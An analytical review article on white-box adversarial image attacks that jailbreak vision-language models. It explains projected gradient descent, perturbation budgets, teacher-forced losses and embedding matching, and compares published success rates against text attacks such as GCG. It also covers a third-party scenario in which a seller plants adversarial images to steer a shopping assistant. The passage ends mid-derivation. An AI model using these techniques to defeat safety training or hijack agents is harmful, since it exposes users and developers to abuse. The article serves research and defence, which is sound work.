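# White-box image attacks on vision-language models: constrained images, teacher forcing and embedding matching

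## How a vision-language model reads an image, and how an image can be optimised against it

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images as well as text and answers in text. Developers usually train these models to refuse some requests. In 2023, several research groups found that a specially altered image could make such a model comply anyway, or write a sentence the attacker had chosen in advance. An attacker who has the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, can compute how each pixel affects the output and keep adjusting the image until the model produces what they want. Researchers call this a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and read the outputs.

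Three families of white-box image attack date from 2023, each with its own explanation of the models' weakness. Qi and colleagues searched among images close to an ordinary photograph and considered the image input the weak point. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, raised the probability of a chosen reply and suspected that better text attacks would steer the language model just as easily. Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh (2023), in *Jailbreak in Pieces*, did not use the language model to compute their attack. They altered a harmless-looking image until the vision encoder, the network that turns an image into vectors, gave it nearly the same vector as a forbidden image. Judging between these explanations requires knowing how the model processes an image.

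### From pixels to next-token probabilities

A digital image is a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue, which the software rescales to between 0 and 1. The vision encoder cuts the grid into square patches and computes a vector for each. A vector that a network uses to represent an image or a piece of text is called an embedding. Most early models used CLIP as their encoder, which OpenAI trained together with a text network so that a picture and its caption receive similar embeddings.

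The language model cannot use these vectors directly, because its own input consists of embeddings for tokens (words or pieces of words), and those have a different length and arrangement. A projection layer, often just one or two layers of arithmetic, maps the encoder's vectors into the language model's input space. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, write the whole chain compactly. With x for the image, q for the question, a for the answer, E for the encoder, P for the projection and f for the language model:

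V = E(x),  Z = P(V),  p(a | x, q) = f(a | [Z ; emb(q)])

V holds one vector per patch, Z holds the same vectors after projection, emb(q) holds the question's token embeddings, and the semicolon means that the two sequences are joined end to end. The projected vectors are the image tokens. An appendix to *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the same process for Qwen2.5-VL, a widely used open model, and notes that the patch vectors go into the context like any other token embedding. The language model then computes a probability for every possible next token, one token is chosen and appended, and the computation repeats.

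An image produces many tokens. *Grounded 3D-Aware Spatial Vision-Language Modeling* (2026) cuts a picture 448 pixels on a side into 14-pixel-square patches, which yields 32 × 32 = 1,024 patch vectors. Some models reduce this number. According to the technical report by Qwen (2025), Alibaba's model team, the projection in Qwen3-VL compresses each two-by-two block of vectors into one token, which would turn the 1,024 vectors into 256 tokens.

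Image tokens enter the model in the same sequence as text tokens but don't resemble them. Lee and colleagues attached a vision encoder to GLM-5.2, a text-only model with 743 billion parameters, and measured the cosine similarity between the average image token and the average text token (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated directions). The similarity was only 0.02 at the model's input, but rose to 0.46 at layer 12 and 0.91 at layer 77, near the output. They kept GLM-5.2 frozen, so a model trained on images and text together may show a different pattern. Still, the figures are consistent with a difference between images and text that all the image attacks rely on. Pixel values vary almost continuously, and the vectors computed from them need not match those of any word, whereas a text attacker must choose from a finite vocabulary. Carlini and colleagues give this restriction as the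 reason gradient descent is unlikely to work well on text.

### Is the encoder still a ready-made part?

In 2023 developers commonly took a public encoder, left its weights unchanged and trained only the projection, sometimes with the language model. The attack in Shayegani and colleagues' *Jailbreak in Pieces* relies on this practice. Shayegani, Al Mamun and colleagues (2023) observe in *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* that a frozen encoder inside a larger product is identical to the copy on the internet. Anyone who downloads that copy has white-box access to one component of a system whose other weights may be secret.

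This description is now dated for the leading models. Lee and colleagues write that most current vision-language models come from updating the encoder and language model together, and Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, treat joint training as common practice. Qwen3-VL is a well-documented example. Its team starts with SigLIP-2, a public encoder of the same general type as CLIP, and trains it further on images of varying resolution. They then freeze the encoder and train only the projection for one stage of about 67 billion tokens. In the next three stages, they train every part on a total of about 2.1 trillion tokens.

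Frozen encoders are still in use. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) names the frozen visual front-end as a principal contemporary use of vision-language encoders, and the model in *Grounded 3D-Aware Spatial Vision-Language Modeling* keeps its SigLIP encoder frozen throughout. A comparison in *From Seeing to Thinking* (2026) suggests that developers might gain little from unfreezing the encoder late in training. In staged post-training of Qwen3-VL-8B, average accuracy was 68.63% with the encoder frozen and 68.42% with it trainable. But that experiment began from a model whose encoder had already been jointly trained, so it shows little about how far such an encoder has moved from the public encoder it started as.

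Some recent models have no separate encoder and pass raw patches through a light embedding layer straight into the language model. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (Ge, Li and Qiu, 2026) names Gemma 4 12B, NEO and Mono-InternVL as public examples at production scale. Chen and colleagues found that such models need more training compute than encoder-based ones to reach the same loss on image-text data, but they extrapolate that the gap closes at around 10²² operations, roughly a thousandth of the compute used to train a recent flagship model.

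| Model | Vision encoder | Link to the language model | Encoder during training | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | CLIP ViT-L | linear layer | frozen | Shayegani and colleagues (survey) |
| Qwen2.5-VL | vision transformer, pre-trained in the manner of CLIP | small multi-layer network | trained jointly from the second stage | *A failure of Imagination* |
| Qwen3-VL | SigLIP-2, trained further | two-layer network | frozen for the first stage, then trained jointly | Qwen |
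| Gemma 4 12B | none | patch embedding | no separate encoder | Ge and colleagues |

Joint training changes the encoder, so an attacker who has only the public version has an approximate copy of the one inside the model. An image optimised on SigLIP-2 may not transfer to the altered SigLIP-2 inside Qwen3-VL, and only testing can show whether it does. This problem does not arise when the developer releases the whole model, as Qwen did, because the download includes the altered encoder. Qwen3-VL also adds features from three levels of the encoder to the first three layers of the language model, so an attack that matches only the encoder's final output leaves those features unmatched. An encoder-free model has no such output to match, but Chen and colleagues found that its shallow layers come to act as an implicit encoder, which an attacker with the full weights could presumably target.

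### Adversarial images and projected gradient descent

An adversarial image is an image optimised to make a model behave as an attacker wants. The attacker first defines a loss, a single number that falls as the model's behaviour approaches the goal. They then compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives, for each pixel value, the rate at which the loss changes as that value rises. If the gradient at some value is −0.8, raising that value by 0.01 lowers the loss by about 0.008. Neural networks are trained with the same calculation, except that the attacker adjusts the image instead of the model's weights.

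Following the gradient without limit may produce an image that looks like coloured static, so many attacks cap the change with a perturbation budget, written ε. The usual measure is the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single value. Authors usually give the budget in 255ths because ordinary image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. A budget on the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, limits the total change but lets an attacker concentrate much of it in one place.

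The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 measures can disagree sharply. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Shifting every value by 16/255 gives an ℓ∞ change of 0.063 and an ℓ2 change of about 24. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives 1 on both measures. An ℓ∞ budget of 16/255 therefore allows only the shift across the whole image, while an ℓ2 budget of 2 allows only the single-value change. Neither measures visibility directly, and the same small change is easier to see in a clear sky than in gravel.

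The standard way of working within a budget is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, describe it as an iterative refinement of the fast gradient sign method, which makes one step along the gradient and stops. PGD makes many small steps and follows each with a projection, a correction that returns the image to the allowed region. For an ℓ∞ budget the update is

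x ← Π( x − α · sign(∇L(x)) )

where ∇L(x) is the gradient, α is the step size and Π is the projection. Only the sign of the gradient counts in this version, so every value with a non-zero gradient moves by the same amount.

For example, one pixel value might start at 0.500, with a budget of 16/255 and a step of 4/255. The budget allows anything from 0.437 to 0.563. If the gradient is negative each time, the loss falls as the value rises, so four steps carry it to 0.516, 0.531, 0.547 and 0.563, all within the budget. The fifth step reaches 0.578, which is 20/255 above the start, and the projection returns it to 0.563. It stays there as long as the gradient keeps its sign. If the sign flips, because changes elsewhere in the picture have altered how this pixel affects the loss, the next step lowers the value to 0.547. The software applies the same rule to all 150,528 values at once and also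 keeps each between 0 and 1, so a value that began at 0.98 can rise by at most 0.02.

Textbooks often describe PGD as taking steps that increase the loss. Shayegani and colleagues present it that way in their survey because the classic aim is to make a classifier wrong, and raising the loss on the correct answer achieves that. Most of the attacks that follow have a target, so their steps decrease the loss for that target. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) gives both forms, with the same limit on the perturbation.

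### What the attacker can read, and whom they need to fool

An attacker with full white-box access can backpropagate from the probability of a reply through the language model, the projection layer and the encoder to the pixels. If the attacker has access only to the encoder, backpropagation has to start at the encoder's output. The attacker can then compute any image's embedding and change the pixels to move it in any chosen direction, but must try the finished image on the real system to find out what the language model will write.

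Authors label this second situation inconsistently. In *Jailbreak in Pieces*, Shayegani and colleagues describe black-box access to the language model, and the survey of the same year classifies their attack as "black-box". Liu and colleagues, like Jain and colleagues, count gradients from the vision encoder as grey-box access. The attacker's abilities are identical in all four texts, so comparing success rates by label requires checking first which weights the attacker had. Of the 65 works that Jain and colleagues characterise in full, 16 assume white-box access, 4 grey-box and 36 black-box, while 9 span several levels.

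Carlini and colleagues distinguish a malicious user, who wants the model to break its developer's rules, from a malicious third party, who plants something in data that an honest user's system will process. In the survey by Shayegani and colleagues, the third party is a seller and the victim is a customer using a shopping assistant. The seller hides adversarial material in the text or pictures of a product page to make the assistant more likely to recommend the product.

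Only the third party has a clear need to hide the change, because their image has to stay on a page that other people look at. Even this need is weaker when the victim is a software agent that fetches pictures nobody will see. A malicious user uploads the picture to their own conversation, so it can look like static. An automatic filter might block it, but if the filter looks for forbidden content, keeping the picture within 16/255 of an ordinary photograph would not obviously affect the result.

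Older work on image classifiers needed a budget because, as Shayegani and colleagues note in their survey, an attacker without one could replace the input with a genuine example of the desired class, and the classifier would label it correctly. This reason does not carry over neatly to a jailbreak, an input that makes a safety-trained model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse, because compliance is a failure whatever the picture shows. A small ε in a jailbreak paper is best read as a claim about stealth or a measure of how little change is enough. Carlini and colleagues say they mostly have no particular practical adversary in mind and use adversarial examples to measure worst-case behaviour.

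### Three families and their overlap

A constrained-image attack is one in which the attacker fixes a set B of permitted images, for instance all those within 16/255 of a given photograph, and PGD keeps the search inside it. The definition does not specify the loss.

Teacher forcing is a way of computing a loss on a response. The attacker chooses a target response with tokens y₁ to yₘ and scores each token as if the model had already produced all the earlier ones. With t for the text prompt, the loss is

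L(x) = − Σ log p(yᵢ | x, t, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

Suppose the target is "blue bicycle", and the model gives "blue" a probability of 0.10 and "bicycle", after "blue", a probability of 0.50. The loss is 2.30 + 0.69, or about 3.0. If a change to the image raises only the first probability, to 0.40, the loss drops to about 1.61. Because the attacker supplies the earlier tokens, one pass through the model yields every term. In free generation, where the model continues from its own earlier tokens, each token would need its own pass. Lee and colleagues minimise the same loss, the negative log-probability of a known answer, when they train their projection layer, but they adjust the layer's weights rather than the image's pixels.

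In embedding matching, the target is an embedding at the encoder's output. The attacker picks a vector h, typically the embedding of another picture, and minimises the distance ‖E(x) − h‖₂. Here the ℓ2 norm measures the distance between two embeddings, not how much the pixels changed. The formula involves only the encoder, so the attacker needs neither the language model nor a target text. The method predates its use for jailbreaks. Shayegani and colleagues credit Zhao and colleagues with matching an image to a target image in this way earlier in 2023, to mislead captioning and question-answering models. The method assumes that the encoder's output largely determines what the language model takes the picture to show. Lee and colleagues have some evidence for this from GLM-5.2. A linear classifier on the projection's output separated object patches from background with a score of 0.96, where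 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and all 78 layers of the language model together added at most 0.03. This evidence is limited, because separating objects from background is very different from predicting a reply.

One attack can satisfy two of the three definitions. Shayegani and colleagues write the response-based attacks of Qi, Carlini, Bagdasaryan and Bailey, each with colleagues, as the single problem of finding the image in B that minimises the loss on the target response. (Their printed formula omits the earlier target tokens, though they mention teacher forcing, which requires them.) A constrained attack on a vision-language model usually has this form. It is constrained because the image must lie in B and teacher-forced because of its loss, so it would still be teacher-forced without B.

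Embedding matching can also be constrained. The formula in *Jailbreak in Pieces* includes B, described as "constraints such as distance", but the algorithm below it has no projection step, so it doesn't guarantee that the result stays within a stated distance of the starting image. The algorithm starts from noise, a white background or a harmless picture and updates the image until the embeddings are close enough.

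The usual surveys divide the field into two or four groups, not three. The background section of *Jailbreak in Pieces* separates image attacks that need the whole model and compute a loss on its output from those that work on embeddings. The 2023 survey makes nearly the same distinction under the headings of white-box and black-box, but this is weak corroboration because all three *Jailbreak in Pieces* authors also co-wrote the survey. Jain and colleagues sort attacks by the attacker's goal: wrong answers, broken safety rules, hijacked control, or corrupted training. They classify *Jailbreak in Pieces* inconsistently, discussing it among the attacks on correctness but listing it among the attacks on safety in their overview of attacker knowledge.

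Constrained images are treated as a third family here, although most of them also belong to the second. The separation is useful because Qi and colleagues drew a conclusion about pixels from attacks whose loss was computed through the entire language model, and the success of such an attack does not by itself show whether the pixels or the language model was responsible.

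## Constrained adversarial images: the view that pixels are the weak input

Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) argued in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* that adding image input to a language model makes it easier to attack, because pixel values vary almost continuously and an image has a huge number of them. They optimized an image to make a model more likely to produce 66 insulting sentences, and found that the same image also made the model comply with harmful requests on quite different subjects.

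The attack clearly worked on the models of 2023. It is harder to say whether the pixels explain its success, partly because text attacks have improved since then.

### Why pixels are easier to search than words

The gradient gives a text attacker a direction in which to move a token's embedding, but a small move produces a vector that matches no token. The attacker can only use the gradient to shortlist replacement tokens, then run the model with each one and keep whichever lowers the loss most. A 32-token prompt with a 10,000-token vocabulary has about 320,000 possible single-token replacements at every step. With an image, the attacker can adjust all the pixel values together, using the direction from one backward pass.

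Qi and colleagues also compare the number of possible inputs. MiniGPT-4, their main test model, turns an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 32 tokens. An image of that size has 150,528 values with 256 levels each, so there are about 10³⁶²⁵⁰⁷ possible images. There are at most 10¹²⁸ possible texts of 32 words from a 10,000-word dictionary. Even with a perturbation budget, there are far more possible images than texts. At ε = 16/255, a value in the middle of the range can still take 33 levels, which leaves more than 10²²⁸⁰⁰⁰ images.

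Such counts are a poor measure of difficulty, though. Most of these images differ in ways that would hardly affect a model. A text of about 90,600 words also has roughly 10³⁶²⁵⁰⁷ versions, and that doesn't make a long prompt easy to optimise. The image attacker's advantage is being able to change pixels in small steps whose effect the gradient predicts fairly well. Even this holds only approximately, because an ordinary image file stores pixel values as whole numbers. Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues (2025) found in *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs* that the rounding from saving an optimised image could break the attack, so they had to allow for it during optimisation.

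The number of pixels matters in another way, which a simple linear score illustrates. Suppose a model multiplied each pixel value by a weight and added up the products:

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose also that every weight was either +0.01 or −0.01, and that the budget was 16/255, or about 0.063. The attacker raises each value with a positive weight by the full budget and lowers each value with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change then raises the score by about 0.0006, so the score rises by 0.06 with 100 pixel values and by about 94 with 150,528. Random noise of the same size would typically move the score by only 0.24 with 150,528 values, because most of its effects cancel. A change that is tiny at every pixel can therefore have a large total effect if the attacker uses the gradient to find which way to change each value.

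This example can't prove that a real encoder behaves the same way. An encoder isn't linear, so its gradient changes as the image changes, and pixel changes whose effects add up near the starting image may cancel further away. The example also keeps the weights at 0.01 for both image sizes, but networks with more inputs usually have smaller weights. If the larger image's weights were small enough that random noise affected both scores equally, its score would move by 2.4 instead of 94, which is still 39 times as far as the smaller image's score.

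Experiments on real models do show this kind of sensitivity. In *FORCE*, Lin, Paren and colleagues (2025) optimised jailbreak images on LLaVA-1.5-7B within a budget of 32/255 and brought the loss close to zero. They then moved the pixels in the direction that raised the loss, and a change of 0.03, or about 8/255, was enough to make the jailbreak fail. Late in the optimisation, the attack's success also came to depend on fine, high-frequency detail that carries little of a picture's meaning.

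However, a jailbreak has to change a model's answers, which is much harder than changing its internal activations. *Mind the Spike* (2026) describes an attack on a pattern of unusually large activations that some images produce inside a vision-language model. Pixel changes of 1/255 or 2/255 altered the pattern in 93% to 100% of attempts on three sizes of Qwen3-VL. Yet the score on ordinary visual questions fell only from 72.0% to 70.4% on the 4-billion-parameter model, and it rose slightly on the 32-billion-parameter model, from 75.1% to 75.7%.

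### Fitting an image to 66 sentences

Qi and colleagues chose a loss computed on text. They collected 66 derogatory sentences about two social groups and about humanity in general, and searched for the image that made the model most likely to produce them. Writing s₁ to s₆₆ for the sentences and B for the set of permitted images, they minimised

L(x) = − log p(s₁ | x) − log p(s₂ | x) − … − log p(s₆₆ | x),  with x in B

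The constrained attacks used PGD to search only images within ε of a photograph of a panda. The unconstrained attack started from random noise and allowed any valid pixel values.

Suppose, for example, that the loss is summed over two sentences in praise of rain, and the model gives them probabilities of one in a million and one in a billion. The loss is then 13.8 + 20.7, or 34.5. Making either sentence a thousand times more likely lowers the loss by 6.9, however unlikely it was before. An image that makes both a thousand times more likely lowers it by 13.8. The loss therefore falls most when a change to the image makes many of the texts more likely at once.

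The formula contains no user request. During optimisation the model receives the image and the sentences, and the attacker puts the finished image in front of an instruction only afterwards. The loss does not reward the model for obeying that instruction, so any effect the image has on whether the model obeys needs an explanation.

Qi and colleagues based their explanation on prompt tuning, a way of adapting a language model without changing its weights. A developer puts extra input before the user's text and adjusts that input on a few examples until the model performs a new task, sometimes about as well as a retrained model would. In MiniGPT-4, an adversarial image likewise becomes 32 vectors in front of the instruction. On their account, the 66 sentences are examples of how a jailbroken model writes, and the image tunes the model to behave like one in general.

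The paper slightly overstates the similarity when it calls image attacks and prompt tuning technically identical. Prompt tuning can usually set the extra vectors to any values, while an image attacker can reach only the vectors that the encoder and projection layer produce for some permitted picture.

The comparison still gives a plausible reason for the wider effect. A single shift towards hostile, uninhibited writing would raise the probability of all 66 sentences together, although an image could in principle raise each one separately. If the same shift made refusals less likely, the model would also comply with requests about other subjects. This mechanism remains a hypothesis, and the later tests measured only its consequences.

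### What happened on MiniGPT-4

For the main test, Qi and colleagues wrote 40 harmful instructions in four categories. They sampled 10 replies to each and judged by hand whether the model had produced the harmful content. They also ran an automated test on 1,225 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that tend to provoke toxic continuations. In this test, they counted a reply as toxic if Perspective API, a public toxicity classifier, scored it above 0.5 on at least one of six attributes. All the figures below are percentages.

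| Input | Identity attacks | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Hostility to humanity | RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered panda | 26.2 | 48.9 | 50.1 | 20.0 | 34.8 |
| Image, ε = 16/255 | 61.5 | 58.9 | 80.0 | 50.0 | 53.6 |
| Image, ε = 32/255 | 70.0 | 74.4 | 87.3 | 73.3 | 59.4 |
| Image, ε = 64/255 | 77.7 | 84.4 | 81.3 | 53.3 | 67.2 |
| Image, no limit | 78.5 | 91.1 | 84.0 | 63.3 | 66.0 |
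| 32 optimised text tokens | 58.5 | 68.9 | 24.0 | 26.7 | 54.8 |

Every adversarial image raised every figure. The increases in disinformation and violence show that the model was not just repeating the 66 sentences the attacker had fitted the image to, because those sentences contained neither.

However, MiniGPT-4 already complied with about half of the requests for disinformation and violence when given an ordinary picture of a panda. Its language model, Vicuna, had learned to refuse by imitating ChatGPT conversations, and evidently had not learned to do so reliably. The increase from 50.1% to 80.0% on violence is large, but the model was weakly defended to begin with.

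A version of LLaVA built on LLaMA-2-Chat is a better test, because Meta had used human feedback as well as example conversations to train that language model to refuse. With an ordinary image, only 9.2% of its replies on RealToxicityPrompts were toxic. Its best adversarial image raised this to 52.3%, a larger increase than on MiniGPT-4. On InstructBLIP, which uses Vicuna as MiniGPT-4 does, the share rose from 34.2% to 61.3%. So the attack did not depend on a weak baseline. The images also worked to some extent on models they had not been fitted to.

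The results for separate categories are less precise than the table suggests. The percentages fit categories of 13, 9, 15 and 3 instructions almost exactly. If those are the sizes, "hostility to humanity" has only three instructions and 30 replies, and its fall from 73.3% at 32/255 to 53.3% at 64/255 is a difference of six replies. Pooling the four categories with these sizes gives about 40% for the unaltered panda, then 67%, 78%, 79% and 82% as the budget grows. Most of the gain came with the smallest budget, and removing the limit added little beyond 32/255.

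### Why a larger budget can do worse

Success on violence fell from 87.3% to 81.3% when the limit on changes to the panda image doubled from 32/255 to 64/255, and the unconstrained image produced slightly fewer toxic continuations than the one at 64/255. Loosening the limit should never reduce an attacker's success, because any image within 32/255 of the panda is also within 64/255 of it and could be reused.

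The guarantee applies only to the loss, and only if the search finds the best image in each set. PGD may not find it, because it follows the gradient from a particular starting point, and the unconstrained search started from noise instead of the panda.

More importantly, the loss measures how likely the model is to write 66 particular sentences when given no instruction, while the evaluators measured whether it carried out 40 separate instructions. The loss can fall because the model becomes less restrained in general, which helps with both, or because the attack fits the wording of the 66 sentences more closely, which may not help with the instructions at all.

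The same divergence appeared in later experiments with other losses. Rahmatullaev and colleagues optimised one image so that Phi-3.5-Vision would begin its reply to any question with a fixed phrase of agreement. They report that the model consistently did so, even for new questions. But a safety classifier judged only 20.5% of its replies unsafe on SafeBench, a set of harmful requests, so the model could evidently produce the phrase and still decline or write something harmless. When they drew the target at random from a list of agreeable phrases, the figure rose to 93.4%.

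The jailbreak images that Lin and colleagues studied failed once the loss rose above 0.28. If that is the summed loss in their formula, the model at that threshold still had about a 76% chance of opening its reply as the attacker wanted, but the harmful answer did not reliably follow.

### How far the effect of the 66 sentences extends

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Benign-to-Toxic Jailbreaking*, repeated the attack on two 2023 models, InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5, with the same 66 sentences and a budget of 32/255. They suspected that the image mainly strengthened the models' tendency to continue text that was already toxic, rather than really breaking their safety training. With an ordinary image and no attack, the two models continued the most toxic openings harmfully about 20% of the time, and the least toxic ones almost never.

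Their suspicion affects how to interpret the test on RealToxicityPrompts, because 71.4% of those prompts are explicitly toxic. The share is 1.5% in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests in mostly neutral language. If Kim and colleagues are right, the image should help the attack much less on AdvBench.

By Perspective API's scores, the image raised InstructBLIP's rate by more percentage points on RealToxicityPrompts than on AdvBench. The rate rose from 29.4% to 51.6% on the former and from 1.2% to 4.8% on the latter. But Perspective API understates the effect on AdvBench because it detects offensive language, and a model can politely explain how to commit a crime. When GPT-4o judged the same kind of output for policy violations, InstructBLIP's rate on AdvBench rose from 14.3% to 48.3%, a larger gain than on RealToxicityPrompts. LLaVA-1.5's results fit the theory better. By GPT-4o's judgement,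 the image raised its rate by 25.5 percentage points on RealToxicityPrompts and by only 6.7 on AdvBench.

The wider effect that Qi and colleagues reported is real but uneven, and on at least one model it was weak when the prompt was not itself hostile. The remedy that Kim and colleagues tried is more informative. They kept the budget at 32/255 but changed the text they fitted the image to, adding harmless openings that the model had to follow with an offensive word. On AdvBench, the success rate for LLaVA-1.5, as judged by GPT-4o, rose from 15.9% to 47.5%. Because the attacker had the same freedom over the pixels in both cases, the threefold difference came from the choice of text, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that access to pixels largely determines the outcome.

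### Are images still easier than text?

Qi and colleagues compared image and text inputs. They replaced the 32 image tokens with 32 text tokens, kept the same 66 sentences and the same loss, and searched for the best tokens by discrete optimisation, without requiring the text to look natural. The text search used about 12 times as much computation and still ended with a higher loss than even the image restricted to 16/255.

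The results on harmful behaviour are less one-sided than the loss curves. The optimised text beat the 16/255 image on disinformation, 68.9% to 58.9%, and slightly on RealToxicityPrompts, 54.8% to 53.6%. On violence, its success rate was only 24.0%, less than half the rate with the plain panda. Images with larger budgets did better than the text on nearly every measure, and the text's pooled success rate was only about 46%. The authors warned that they had no theoretical guarantee and that better search methods might narrow the gap.

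Such a method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), appeared within weeks. It uses the gradient to propose many token replacements, tests hundreds of the resulting prompts at each step and keeps the best. *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (Rando, Korevaar and colleagues, 2024) compared GCG with image optimisation on Meta's Chameleon-7B, using the same objective for both. The images succeeded on 71.3% of 80 harmful prompts and GCG on 63.8%, a difference of six prompts. The images needed roughly a third of the computation. Their advantage in success rate was much smaller than in 2023, although the models and tests differ too much to treat the two figures as a trend.

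Chameleon is also a good test of whether continuity matters, because it converts each image into 1,024 discrete tokens from a fixed vocabulary before the language model receives it. This step blocks the gradient, so Rando and colleagues trained a small network to approximate it smoothly and sent the gradient through that instead. Their 71.3% success rate was measured with the approximation in place. When they restored the real conversion step, the same kind of image succeeded on 47.5% of prompts, well below GCG's 63.8%. For images made with a second version of the approximation, restoring the real step reduced the success rate from 70.0% to zero.

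This supports part of Qi and colleagues' argument. The image still had at least 150,000 adjustable values, but it lost its advantage over text once the model rounded its representation to discrete tokens. Continuity seems to have mattered more than the number of possible images. However, a closer approximation of the rounding step might have produced images that still worked after the actual rounding.

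In 2025 Rahmatullaev and colleagues compared optimised images with a GCG suffix, a string of tokens added to the end of each request, on four models from 2023 and 2024. The figures are the percentages of replies on SafeBench that the classifier Llama Guard labelled unsafe.

| Attack | Phi-3.5-Vision | Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | Qwen2-VL-2B | LLaVA-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1.9 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 18.5 |
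| GCG suffix | 26.6 | 23.7 | 40.1 | 33.2 |
| Image, one target phrase | 20.5 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 43.2 |
| Image, varied target phrases | 93.4 | 65.0 | 72.9 | 87.3 |

With varied targets, the images easily outperform the suffix. But Rahmatullaev and colleagues optimised each image on the model it attacked, while the suffix appears to be a general-purpose one taken from earlier work. The table therefore compares white-box images with transferred text, which must explain some of the gap. With a single target phrase, the image did worse than the suffix on Phi-3.5-Vision. The image budgets were also generous, at 0.1 to 0.5, or about 26/255 to 128/255 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

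The images may also succeed because developers have done most of their safety training on text. Lin and colleagues write that text attacks have become less effective as this training has improved, while models remain weakly trained against attacks through newer inputs. If so, an attacker's advantage could shrink with more training on images, even though pixel space would have as many dimensions as before.

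Rando and colleagues defended Chameleon with Circuit Breakers, a method that alters a model's internal representations. They trained the defence only on text attacks, yet it stopped images better than text. New images optimised against the defended model succeeded on at most 3.8% of prompts, compared with 10.0% for the text attack GCG. The defended model often wrote gibberish, so the defence was not usable, but the result suggests that some of the weakness lies in parts of the model that images and text share.

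On balance, the evidence favours the narrower half of Qi and colleagues' claim, that gradient search takes less compute through a continuous image than through text. This held in both direct comparisons. The broader half, that images are inherently the weaker input, has less support, because a better text search made up much of the difference on one model and safety training explains an unknown share of the rest.

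### What the budget is for when the attacker is the user

Qi and colleagues point out that their adversarial images need not be imperceptible, since a user has no need to hide the change, and that defences which assume a small perturbation no longer apply. Cleaning the image with a diffusion model did reduce toxic output, but a user who runs an open model locally can skip that step. Rando and colleagues dropped the perturbation budget because their attacker has nothing in the image to preserve.

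The budget in Qi and colleagues' own tests still helps measure how little change is enough. On RealToxicityPrompts, a budget of 16/255 produced more than half of the largest increase they observed, so rejecting heavily distorted images would leave much of the problem in place.

Attackers may also restrict the image to strengthen the attack on models not used for optimisation, rather than to control the image's appearance. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes limits that include a penalty on abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. These limits steer the optimiser towards features that several models share and away from detail that works on only one. However, they can only raise the lowest achievable loss on the model used for optimisation.

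An attacker who plants an image on someone else's web page still needs a small budget to keep the changes hard to notice. Results on recent models suggest that very small budgets are enough to change what a model sees. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026) describes a white-box attack that replaces chosen content in a model's perception of an image while changing no pixel value by more than 4/255. The authors conclude that robustness evaluations should not treat budgets below 4/255 as safe. They have not tested whether the altered images survive re-encoding, which many websites apply to every upload.

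With pixel changes limited to 8/255, *PA-Attack* (2026) lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B on RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday photographs, from 73.3% to 57.0%. An older attack with the same limit lowered it only to 68.2%. Both attacks worked through the vision encoder and were designed to cause wrong answers, not to jailbreak the model. The results are newer evidence that small pixel changes can mislead a current model. But a model that misreads a street scene may still refuse a harmful request, so they don't show how easily an image within the same limit could make one comply.

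The choice of loss again makes a large difference. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) compares two attacks on Granite-Vision-3.2-2B, a small open model from IBM. Optimising an image through the whole model could take more than 20 minutes without success, while optimising it through the vision encoder alone, without the language model, took about 100 seconds. Both attacks optimised the same number of continuous pixel values, so the difference did not come from the input.

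## Teacher-forcing optimisation: the view that the language model can be steered through its image input

Carlini and colleagues also attacked vision-language models with altered images in 2023, but they traced the root of the problem to the way developers train models to behave rather than to images. This training improves replies to the requests people usually send, whereas an attacker looks for the input that produces the worst reply, however odd. If training has only made bad replies rare, the inputs that produce them should still exist, in text as well as in images. On this view, images matter because their continuous pixel values make such inputs easier to find.

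### Text attacks that missed known answers

In mid-2023 the best optimised text attacks rarely worked on chat models. Carlini and colleagues tested two of them, ARCA and GBDA, using each to alter 30 tokens to make a model write a chosen toxic phrase. When the altered tokens came after the user's question, ARCA succeeded in 84% of attempts on GPT-2, an older model without safety training, but in only 8% on Vicuna, which had some. GBDA succeeded in 16% of attempts on GPT-2 and 1% on Vicuna.

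Either Vicuna was robust or the attacks were poor. To find out which, the authors built tests that each had at least one known solution. They took passages from Wikipedia, put as many as a million short token sequences in front of each, and recorded which sequences made GPT-2 continue with a token that normally had a probability of about one in a million. ARCA found a solution in 11.1% of the tests and GBDA in 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens to adjust, the figures rose only to 30.6% and 9.5%.

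The attack missed most of the solutions known to exist, so its failure on Vicuna is only weak evidence that Vicuna is safe. But the test used only GPT-2 and harmless continuations, so it could not show that Vicuna had hidden weaknesses. The next experiments used images to look for such weaknesses.

### Scoring a whole reply at once

Ideally, an attacker would let the model generate a reply, score it for toxicity and backpropagate the score's gradient to the pixels. But generating the reply takes one pass through the model per token, and gradients cannot flow directly through the step that picks each token.

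Teacher forcing avoids both problems because the attacker fixes the reply in advance. With x for the image and t for the text prompt, the probability of a target with tokens y₁ to yₘ is a product:

p(y₁ … yₘ | x, t) = p(y₁ | x, t) · p(y₂ | x, t, y₁) · … · p(yₘ | x, t, y₁ … yₘ₋₁)

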